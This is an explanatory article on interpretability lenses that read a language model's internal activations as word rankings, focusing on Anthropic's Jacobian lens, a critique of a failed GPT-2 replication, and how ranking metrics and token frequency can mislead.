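# Replication failures and hidden confounds in interpretability: how to check a lens before trusting its rankings

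## What a lens is, and what its rankings claim

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. A lens is one of the easier ways around this problem. It turns the activations at some point inside the model into a ranking of words. The output looks like language, which makes lenses attractive but also a little dangerous, because a list of words can look meaningful for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

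In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, with a large set of experiments on its Claude models. Other people have tried it on models they could download, and their results conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from details that don't appear in the ranked list of words a lens produces.

### The vector that a lens decodes

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector (and, through attention, the vectors at earlier positions) and adds something to it:

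$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's contribution. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, a residual stream with 1,600 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

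Because the layers only ever add, the model's output is a function of the residual stream at any layer plus everything that the later layers contribute:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)$$

The lenses below all keep $W_U$ and the normalisation. They differ in what they put in place of the later layers.

### Three lenses

The logit lens puts nothing there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and decoded them as if they had come from the end:

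$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This need not work, since a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same function, leaving the readout as gibberish. The explanation nostalgebraist offered is that adding to a running vector tends to keep one coordinate system throughout, and that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the rankings were typically nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses such as words of the right part of speech, then something close to the final answer.

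The logit lens worked less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two openly released models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also found that, averaged over a lot of text, the lens was biased towards certain vocabulary items, giving them more probability than the model's own output did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 or 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion, differed by 0.0068 bits. A bias as large as GPT-Neo's is a problem for anyone who scores ranks, because a favoured word will rank well whatever the prompt.

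Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through an affine map, meaning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues trained one such map per layer to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution. This reduced the bias and improved the predictions. But because each map is trained to match the model's final output, it will use anything in the vector that helps predict that output.

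The J-lens uses derivatives instead of training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small nudge to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, gives the size of each shift. Averaging it over prompts $p$, positions $t$ and all $t' \ge t$ gives one matrix per layer:

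$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t \le t'}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix recovers the logit lens. At $t' = t$, the derivative always contains the identity, because the later layers add to $h_\ell$ rather than replace it. The J-lens adds to this identity term an average of how those layers respond. For $t' > t$, there is no identity term, and that part of the average contains only effects that attention carries from one position to another.

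The default fit uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and each sequence needs one backward pass through the model for every coordinate of the residual stream. In practice, the lens differs from the formula in small ways. The lens that Gurnee and colleagues used for most of their results stops at the penultimate layer, not the final one. Anthropic's released code, *jacobian-lens*, sums over target positions before averaging over source positions, whereas the formula averages throughout. If every pair of positions counts equally and all sequences have the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation cancels, though some other discrepancies of this kind do matter.

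A derivative and a trained map can give different answers even though both are linear approximations to the same layers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked for a public review, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A regression learns what tends to accompany a concept by the end of the model, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative captures only the effect of an infinitesimal push, which is too small to trigger that further processing. Suppose a later layer adds "Paris" in full whenever "France" passes some threshold. The two then occur together across a corpus, so a regression gives the link a large weight. The derivative is zero away from the threshold, so the J-lens keeps "France" and does not add "Paris".

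### One prompt through each lens

A model that completes the prompt "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" with "Paris" may first work out France. A concept like this, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, is a hidden intermediate. The invented readouts below show what rankings at the last token look like.

| Depth in the model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
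|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | word fragments | the, located, a | word fragments |
| Halfway | word fragments | Paris, London, Rome | country, France, French |
| Three quarters | France, Paris, French | Paris, Rome, Lyon | France, Paris, capital |
| Last layer | Paris, the, located | Paris, the, located | Paris, the, located |

They follow the pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question whose hidden intermediate was Mars and whose answer was red. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 percent of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent onward, and in places it ranked "Mars" lower, behind words that would make better next tokens. The team also found that in the earliest third of the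 model, nearly all of the tuned lens's predictive advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

### Next word, later word, working step

People read at least three different claims into a ranking with "France" at the top, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the model will say "France" next. This is easy to check against the model's output, and the tuned lens is designed to predict it. The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard that as a feature, with some justification given their aims, but it means that a test of next-token prediction cannot by itself refute their method.

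Another is that the model may say "France" later. The J-lens captures this by averaging over later positions ($t' > t$). Nanda explains it with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model looks up basketball, Chicago and much else before later words show which fact the sentence needs. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon after. However, the matrix averages over a thousand unrelated prompts, so a high rank means only that vectors like this one tend to raise the odds of the word across contexts. The word's absence from a particular text would not show that the ranking was wrong.

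The claim people care about most is that the model is computing with "France", in the sense that a later step takes it as input. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the plain-language summary of the research, describes a word in the J-lens as being "on its mind", which slides from the looser claim to this one rather quickly. A ranking cannot establish it. An intervention can, at least in part, and the usual one here is the swap test. For each token the J-lens has a direction in the residual stream, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$. With $V$ holding the directions for two tokens as its columns, the experimenter computes the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$ (where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), exchanges the two entries to get $\sigma(c)$, and writes the result back:

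$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the vector and left the rest of it unchanged, Claude's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual questions, such swaps made the matching new answer the model's top answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

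Their experiments also show that a J-lens ranking doesn't reliably indicate what the model uses for a task. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages with different tasks, and the name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often for every task. Swapping it for another language changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so that task didn't depend on the word. In another experiment, a model broke lines at roughly the right column, so it had to be tracking the character count somehow, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did so.

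A successful swap doesn't prove that the model used the swapped concept as an intermediate step. Nanda points out that, given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might get Paris by adding a general notion of Frenchness to a separate notion of a capital. Swapping "France" would then change the answer even though France was not a step on the way. The Eiffel Tower prompt is even more ambiguous, because the tower is in Paris and a model could get there by association, without using the country. However, in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate took effect at a median of about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, which is hard to explain if both swaps change the same thing. Nanda found that persuasive for Claude, although on some prompts he tried with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well.

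### What the J-lens paper claims over the logit lens

Gurnee and colleagues claim a more modest advantage for the J-lens over the logit lens than their paper's title suggests. The two lenses nearly coincide in the last several layers. In earlier layers, they claim that the J-lens recovers readable intermediates at depths where the logit lens returns noise, and that removing or swapping J-lens directions has a larger effect on the output. The J-lens did better on all six of their test prompt sets, by a small margin on two. They also grant that the logit lens is very useful in practice and picks up much of the same content.

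The bigger claim, about the model, is that the concepts the J-lens finds form a small shared workspace that holds a few dozen items at a time. On this view, the model uses the workspace for multi-step reasoning and for reporting on itself, but mostly doesn't need it for fluent text and simple recall. One could accept that the workspace exists but doubt that the J-lens is the best way to study it. Nanda comes close to that position. He believes both claims but finds the one about the lens much less interesting.

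The authors say that the J-lens captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely. Its main limit is that it has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can name only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The authors suspect that this limit explains some of their failed swaps. At some positions the top words made no sense to them, and they do not know whether those words are noise from the averaging or real content they failed to recognise. They also do not know why the lens yields so little in the first third of the model. The early layers may hold nothing that could be put into words, or the lens may fail to read them.

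### Scoring a ranking

To compare lenses over many prompts, researchers fix a target token for each prompt, such as "France", record its rank $r_i$ in the lens's list, and boil the $n$ ranks down to one number. The common summaries come from older work on search and on link prediction, where a program ranks candidate facts to fill gaps in a database. The median rank is the middle value. The top-$k$ hit rate is the share of prompts with $r_i \le k$. The mean reciprocal rank is

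$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

and lies between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. Nanda used its inverse, the harmonic mean of the ranks. Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the hit rate, pass@k, which counts a target as found if it reaches the top $k$ at any layer.

These summaries can disagree about which lens is better. Here are two made-up lenses on five prompts:

| | Lens A | Lens B |
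|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the target | 1, 3, 40, 2,000, 30,000 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 |
| Mean rank | 6,409 | 32 |
| Median rank | 40 | 30 |
| Top-10 hit rate | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Lens B scores better on the mean and the median, and Lens A scores better on the other two measures. Someone who reads the top ten words would find the target twice with A and never with B, so A is better for that use, even though it fails badly on two prompts.

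Each of these metrics leaves out information. The hit rate treats a miss at rank $k+1$ the same as a miss at the bottom of the list, which is why *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) rates it less suitable for comparing models. The same paper describes the mean reciprocal rank as a softened hit rate. A single very bad rank can distort a mean, and *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++* (2023) gives this as the reason people often prefer the median. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) points out that a mean rank of 10 is excellent among a million candidates but no better than chance among 20. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a random ordering gives a mean rank of about 25,000. A median of 500 is far better than that, but no reader would scroll down to word 500, and a fixed list of common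 words might do as well. Some code also counts the best rank as 0 instead of 1, which makes its reciprocal undefined.

### Reproduction, replication and the places where a result can break

Reproduction means running the original authors' code on their data to recover their numbers. Replication means testing the same claim with new code, new data or a new model. The US National Academies make much the same distinction in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), as do Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 101 papers for *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* and found people using the terms interchangeably. Raff and colleagues note that a result can reproduce exactly and still mean nothing if the experiment was flawed. The National Academies stress that a failed replication doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake, and that whether a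 result replicated is often a matter of degree.

The distinction matters for the J-lens because Anthropic released the code and the test prompts but does not release Claude's weights. Outsiders can't run the method on the models behind the published numbers, so nearly every independent test is a replication on a different model. When such a test fails, the original claim may be false, it may hold for Claude but not for the other model, or the new test may have gone wrong.

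That can happen in several places. The first is decoding, the step that turns a vector into a word list. Even the normalisation leaves choices open here. For example, nostalgebraist's original plots used vectors after layer normalisation but before its learned rescaling. The second is fitting, for the lenses that need it, where the choices include which text to use, how many prompts, and how the average treats extreme values. Errors in the code can also be hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, went through four wrong attempts at matching the reference conventions, such as whether "layer $\ell$" means the vector entering a block or leaving it. All four returned plausible numbers, and the errors were found only by comparison with a published lens.

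The scoring task can also fail if the target is a word the model didn't need to compute, or if the model can't answer the question. Controls are needed to tell whether a good score means anything, and the most basic control is a list that doesn't depend on the input. The choice of model affects all of this, because a small model from 2019 may not do the silent two-step reasoning that a lens is supposed to reveal.

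## A failed replication: the Jacobian lens on GPT-2

GPT-2 is an obvious choice for an outsider testing a new lens because anyone can download it, its smallest version runs on a laptop, and people have used the logit lens on it since 2020. In 2026 a self-described beginner tried the Jacobian lens (J-lens) on it and posted the results online. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and, by the author's count, at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The author tried more data, a correction for word frequency, a sparser matrix, a different choice of text positions and the larger model, and concluded that none of these changes fixed the problem.

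The author published enough numbers for a reader to check the reasoning. The negative result holds up, but some of the conclusions drawn from it don't, and a few of the figures are bad in a way that needs a separate explanation.

### The implementation and the two scores

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 coordinates and 124 million parameters. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, 1,024 coordinates and 355 million parameters. All lenses agree after the last layer, which leaves 11 layers to compare in GPT-2 small and 23 in GPT-2 medium.

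The author had only an Intel Mac, which current versions of PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, no longer support, so they wrote a new version of the method to run on a CPU. They had AI help on all of the code and used Anthropic's released code only as a reference. Even with only 30 sequences of text, the first fit took 23,040 backward passes through the model, one per coordinate for each sequence.

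The author first ran two checks. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, the J-lens matched the logit lens exactly, as it should. The author also compared the computed derivatives with finite differences, which are found by nudging an activation slightly, running the rest of the network, and dividing the shift in the output by the size of the nudge. The largest relative error was $8.4 \times 10^{-7}$. This comparison needed double-precision arithmetic because GPT-2's late layers hold values so large that small differences are lost to rounding at ordinary precision. These are good checks on the decoding and the individual derivatives, but they don't test which derivatives go into the average.

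Metric A, the main score, uses the rank the lens gives to the model's own top next token. A layer's score is the median rank over 60 held-out prompts, so lower is better. Metric B compares the lenses on the tokens one to five positions ahead, reading from layer 9 only. It measures differences in nats (natural-log units), where a gap of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

On Metric A, the logit lens had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and fell to between 5 and 38 only in the last two. On Metric B, the J-lens was 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at all five distances.

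### Five times the data

The author's first worry was the sample size, since the replication used thirty sequences and Anthropic used a thousand. The difference may matter less than it seems. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues varied the sample from 1 to 1,000 sequences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the J-lens beat both other lenses at finding hidden intermediates with as few as 10. According to the notes to the released code, *jacobian-lens*, about 100 sequences are usable.

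The author refitted the lens on 150 sequences, and it still did worse at every layer. Its median ranks at the first nine layers were 11,184, 12,717, 9,493, 3,596, 4,351, 1,756, 2,035, 457 and 405, and its median rank reached single digits only at the last layer. The gap on Metric B was now 8.6 to 9.1 nats.

The author describes these results as essentially the same as before. The verdict is the same, but the ranks may not be. In the frequency test, the author reports a starting rank of 2,759 for the J-lens at layer 0, compared with 11,184 for the first layer here. The author doesn't specify which fit each test used. If the lower figure comes from the 30-sequence fit, then using five times as much data made the rank about four times worse. More data shouldn't normally make an average worse, but it can when a few sequences have enormous derivatives. If the lower figure comes from another setting,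 the tests had different starting points and their numbers can't be compared directly.

### A rank worse than chance

The frequency test began with a comment from another reader, who had noticed that part of any lens readout on GPT-2 is the same for every input. It comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the vector by learned factors $\gamma$ and then adds a learned constant $\beta$. With $\hat{x}$ for the vector after standardising, the scores are

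$$\text{logits} = W_U(\gamma \odot \hat{x}) + W_U\beta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The second term doesn't depend on the prompt or on the choice of lens. The author measured its correlation with the logarithm of each token's frequency, in a sample of 300,000 tokens, and got 0.656, close to the commenter's 0.67. So both lenses give common words a head start.

The author then subtracted this term from both lenses. At layer 0, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's went from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens was still worse at all 11 layers, so the author concluded that frequency could not explain its worse performance.

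That conclusion is fair but incomplete, because a median rank of 40,992 is much worse than chance. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median rank of about 25,000. With 60 independent prompts, chance would typically move that median by about 3,000 places in either direction, but the observed median is some 16,000 places further down the list. The prompts are not fully independent, since many probably share a next token such as "the" or a comma, so one shouldn't put an exact probability on this result. Still, a merely noisy lens would give the model's preferred word a median rank near the middle of the list. This lens gave it a median rank in the bottom fifth, so something was systematically pushing those words down.

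A flipped sign in the code could explain part of this result, but not all of it, because reversing the list would only bring the target up to about rank 9,300. The code might also subtract the constant twice, which would push common words down in both lenses. Even correct code could produce this result. If a few very large coordinates dominate the product $J_\ell h_\ell$, the lens returns almost the same list for every prompt, and that list may happen to have common words near the bottom.

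The test was also unfair to both lenses, because the target was the word that the model ranked first with the constant included. A lens without the constant is at a disadvantage even if it reads the activation perfectly, and the model's own final output might fail the same test without the constant. A better test would have removed the constant from the model's output too and chosen the targets again, or left it in and scored the constant by itself as a third lens. The second option would also have shown how much of the logit lens's rank of 43 at layer 0 came from the prompt.

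### Seven wins for a list of commas

The author next made the fitted matrix sparse by keeping only its largest entries and setting the rest to zero, hoping to find a cleaner structure. At the sparsest setting, which kept 1 percent of the entries, the J-lens now won at 7 of 11 layers.

The author distrusted this result and looked at the tokens. The top five at each position were all generic filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across all 60 prompts. The surviving entries traced back to two of the three GPT-2 coordinates that other researchers had identified as outliers with values far larger than the rest. The author concluded that the thresholded lens returned much the same list whatever the prompt, and that this raised its score on Metric A.

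Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The right comparison for the nine distinct tokens is the number of distinct tokens among the 60 targets, which the author doesn't give. If the model mostly predicted commas and "the", that number might be close to nine. The outlier explanation is also incomplete. One percent of a 768 by 768 matrix is about 5,900 entries, but the rows and columns of two coordinates contain only 3,068. If the threshold applied to the whole matrix, those two coordinates account for at most about half of the surviving entries.

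Even so, the diagnosis is probably right. If a nearly constant list of filler beats the logit lens at seven layers, then the logit lens's score at those layers is no evidence that it reads anything from the prompt either. The author treats the seven wins as a false positive for the J-lens, but doesn't mention that they count equally against the test the logit lens had won 11 to 0. At those layers, Metric A can't distinguish a lens that has found the model's emerging answer from one that returns common words. The unmodified J-lens did worse than both at guessing the next token, which still needs explaining, but that doesn't show it is worse than the logit lens at reading the model's state.

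### Leaving out the first tokens

The largest improvement came from the choice of positions. A parameter called skip_first leaves the first few tokens of each sequence out of the average. Early positions can behave oddly, because later tokens often attend to them regardless of content. The author fitted the lens with three values:

| Positions skipped | J-lens median rank, averaged over early layers |
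|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers each time. The author concluded that tuning helped but not enough, and that the best setting was still roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. That ratio holds only where the logit lens has a rank of about 4. At layer 0, where the logit lens had a rank of 43, a J-lens rank of 408 would be less than 10 times worse.

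The bigger problem is that the test stopped while the lens was still improving. Skipping the first 16 positions cut the rank by a factor of 4.3, and skipping the next 16 cut it by a further factor of 4.7. Three points are too few to show where the improvement would level off, but there is no sign of it by 32, so 408 is only the best rank among the settings tried. The pattern is also odd if the cause is a single anomalous token at the start of each sequence, because skipping 16 positions would already have removed that token and skipping 32 should have changed little more.

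On Claude, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that leaving out the first several tokens did not meaningfully improve the lens. Either GPT-2's early positions are much more disruptive than Claude's, or the new code handles them differently.

The 150-sequence refit, which was meant to rule out a shortage of data, has an average rank of 8,268 over its first five layers, close to the table's 8,320 for skipping no positions. Unless that is a coincidence, the refit included every early position. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, which follows Anthropic's reference code, instead skips the first 16. With that setting, the GPT-2 lens would still have lost, but by only about a quarter as much in the early layers.

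### Does the gap grow with the model?

The last test used GPT-2 medium instead of GPT-2 small. The author reasoned that if the J-lens needs a larger model to show its advantage, the gap should shrink with size. The author reports that the gap instead widened on Metric B, which they consider the more important score here because it tests the future tokens that the J-lens is supposed to capture.

The figures point the other way. The table converts each gap from nats into the factor by which the two lenses' probabilities differ.

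| Distance ahead | Gap on GPT-2 medium (nats) | As a ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 4.970 | 144 |
| 2 tokens | 6.753 | 857 |
| 3 tokens | 7.239 | 1,393 |
| 4 tokens | 7.179 | 1,312 |
| 5 tokens | 7.277 | 1,447 |

On GPT-2 small, the gap in the larger fit was 8.6 to 9.1 nats at every distance, a ratio of about 5,400 to 9,000. The gap on GPT-2 medium is smaller at all five distances. It does widen within GPT-2 medium as the target moves further away. The author describes this increase as steady, but the gap dips at the fourth token, and nearly all of the growth happens between the first token and the third. By the author's criterion, a gap that shrinks as the model grows would favour the idea that the J-lens improves with scale. A comparison of two small models can't establish that, as the author acknowledges for the opposite conclusion.

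The write-up also leaves readers to work out which lens did better. It reports the gaps as negative numbers, defined as the logit lens's value minus the J-lens's, but doesn't say what the values are. A negative gap means that the J-lens did better if the values are log-probabilities, where higher is better, but that the logit lens did better if they are losses, where lower is better. Losses are much more plausible. If the values were log-probabilities, the logit lens would have to give the actual next token a typical probability below 1 in 5,000, at a layer where it already ranks the model's own choice near the top.

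Assuming the logit lens did win, the size of the gap on GPT-2 small raises the same puzzle as the rank of 40,992. A uniform guess over the vocabulary has a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats per token. If the logit lens has a loss of only 3 nats, which would be generous for a token several positions ahead, then the J-lens has a loss of around 12, worse than a uniform guess. It must be assigning high probability to the wrong tokens, which is again a systematic failure rather than an absence of signal.

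The one win on Metric A is a smaller slip. At layer 0 of GPT-2 medium, the J-lens had a median rank of 221 and the logit lens 220. Since lower is better, that is a loss by one place, and the count should be 0 of 23 unless the author swapped the two numbers. (The write-up seems to mix two conventions for ranks. It gives the logit lens a range of 1 to 43 across all layers and elsewhere a "near-perfect" rank of 0, although refitting the J-lens can't change the logit lens.)

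At layer 0 of GPT-2 medium, the two lenses' ranks differ by only one place, which is too little to matter. At the same layer of GPT-2 small, the J-lens rank was 2,759 and the logit lens rank was 43, so the J-lens did about 12 times better on the larger model and the logit lens about 5 times worse. One possible reason for the near-tie is that both readouts there consist mostly of the shared constant. If so, neither would depend much on the activation, and the near-tie would not be evidence about which lens is better.

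### Three explanations

The first explanation is that the author tested the wrong claim. Anthropic's team had already reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token, so its loss on Metric A is consistent with the original paper. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and the logit lens assigned nearly perpendicular directions to words, and no two lenses agreed on a top word, so bad ranks in GPT-2's first few layers are to be expected. In Claude's final few layers, all the lenses converged on the next token, and the GPT-2 lens also reached single-digit ranks at the end.

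Metric B is closer to the purpose of the J-lens, but it isn't the right test either. The fitted matrix averages over all later positions in a sequence, not just the next five, and much of any five-token stretch is punctuation and words like "of". The author took the experiment to be a direct test of Anthropic's claim that the J-lens corrects for changes in representation between layers. Anthropic's evidence for that claim came from tests on hidden intermediates, and the author ran none of them, although the prompts were public. The choice of tests explains well why the J-lens lost, but it doesn't explain ranks below chance.

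GPT-2 may also have no effect to find. The J-lens is supposed to help where the logit lens breaks down, and the logit lens mostly works on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues called the logit lens brittle in general but thought it worked reasonably well on GPT-2. The replicator cites them on this point and accepts that the logit lens is unusually strong there. A model this small may also do too little silent multi-step reasoning for any lens to detect, even with the right prompts. Neel Nanda, who replicated the core claims for *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, used Qwen 3.6 27B, which is about 200 times the size of GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 has no effect to find, the replication result is correct for GPT-2 but provides almost no evidence about Claude. Repeating the test on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens does badly, would be more informative.

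The remaining possibility is a bug. A mistake in the averaging could produce the rank of 40,992, the apparent deterioration with more data and the extreme sensitivity to early positions, and neither of the author's checks would have caught it. Plausible-looking output doesn't rule out a bug, as the four wrong versions behind *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* showed. However, an engineer who separately fitted the lens on GPT-2 medium also found that the unmodified version was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. A bug is therefore unlikely to explain why the Jacobian lens did worse, though it could still explain how much worse.

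More than one of these explanations could be true. The Jacobian lens most likely lost because the test was wrong, and lost so badly because of something in the fit, either a coding error or GPT-2's own outliers. An easy way to tell those last two apart would be to fit the lens with both Anthropic's code and the author's, using the same 150 sequences and skipping the same positions, then compare the two matrices entry by entry. If they match, the strange numbers come from GPT-2 rather than a coding error.

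## How token frequency produces good ranks

The filler list beat the logit lens at seven layers of GPT-2 small because ordinary text is full of filler. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that the ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25 percent of English Wikipedia, depending on how a model splits words. A lens that always ranks those ten tokens near the top will often rank the right answer highly, whatever the activation contains. A lens can do this without being designed to, because the normalisation and unembedding it takes from the model already encode how common each token is.

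### Where the frequency comes from

In GPT-2, part of every readout comes from the bias $\beta$, the constant that the final normalisation (LayerNorm) adds after rescaling the standardised vector $\hat{x}$ by $\gamma$. A second constant part comes from $\mu$, the average of $\hat{x}$ over many prompts at the layer in question. With $w_t$ for token $t$'s row in the unembedding matrix, the token's logit is

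$$z_t = \underbrace{w_t \cdot \beta}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot \mu)}_{\text{average activation}} + \underbrace{w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot (\hat{x} - \mu))}_{\text{this prompt}}$$

Only the last term depends on the prompt. If a lens distorts the activation, that term becomes noise, but the other two still rank the vocabulary as before. Standardising makes this worse because it scales every vector to the same length, so the lens returns a full ranking at the usual strength even when it recovers no signal. The less signal there is, the more the constant terms determine the order.

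Training tends to make the bias encode token frequency. Without any context, the best prediction gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency $p(t)$, which requires logits of $\log p(t)$ plus a constant. If $w_t \cdot \beta$ supplies these logits, the rest of the network only has to adjust them for the context.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found this in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks. In GPT-2 small, $w_t \cdot \beta$ had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency in the training text. The correlation of 0.656 in the failed GPT-2 replication is the same effect. They then deleted $\beta$ and measured how far the model's average prediction moved from the corpus frequencies and how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the table,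 higher divergence means a worse match to the corpus, and higher perplexity means worse prediction.

| GPT-2 version | Divergence with β | Divergence without β | Perplexity with β | Perplexity without β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The bias favors common words strongly in the smallest model and very little in the two largest. This might help explain why the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 was 43 on GPT-2 small but 220 on GPT-2 medium, where the bias favors common words less. But with $\beta$ in place, all four models match the corpus equally well, so the larger ones must get most of their frequency information from somewhere else.

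Many newer models have no $\beta$. The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), and this simpler normalisation has no bias term. Frequency can still enter through the average activation, $\mu$. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that the logarithm of a token's average output probability varies roughly linearly along one direction shared by all the unembedding vectors, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training. An activation with a component along that direction raises or lowers every token's score according to its log frequency. If the typical activation has such a component, $\mu$ brings token frequency into the ranks, as $\beta$ does in GPT-2 small.

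The frequency component can also change from prompt to prompt. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M that shift each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. The less certain the model was, the closer its output came to the token frequency distribution. One neuron did this by suppressing common tokens, so they infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. The logit lens skips the later layers and so misses these neurons, while a fitted lens can reproduce part of their average effect. Two lenses with the same unembedding can therefore favour common words to different degrees, and one can score higher than the other for that reason alone.

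### Longer vectors and English words

Frequency may also affect the prompt-dependent term, whose size is proportional to the length of the token's unembedding vector. Tokens with long vectors therefore have logits that vary more. A top-k list contains only the highest logits, so it favours those tokens even if their average logit is no higher.

A small difference in the spread of logits can give one group of tokens most of the top ranks. Suppose a vocabulary has two groups of 25,000 tokens each, and every logit is random noise with a mean of zero, so the activation carries no information. If the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, about 50 tokens will score above 3.5, and about 44 of them will come from the second group.

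Neel Nanda raises this possibility in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The J-lens results on multilingual prompts suggest that Claude represents concepts in English by default. Nanda points out that English tokens might have longer unembedding vectors, perhaps because they are more common, and would then fill the top of the list whatever language the concept was in. He did not measure this, and on balance he still thinks the paper's evidence favours English as the default. He doesn't regard the question as crucial to the paper's main claims.

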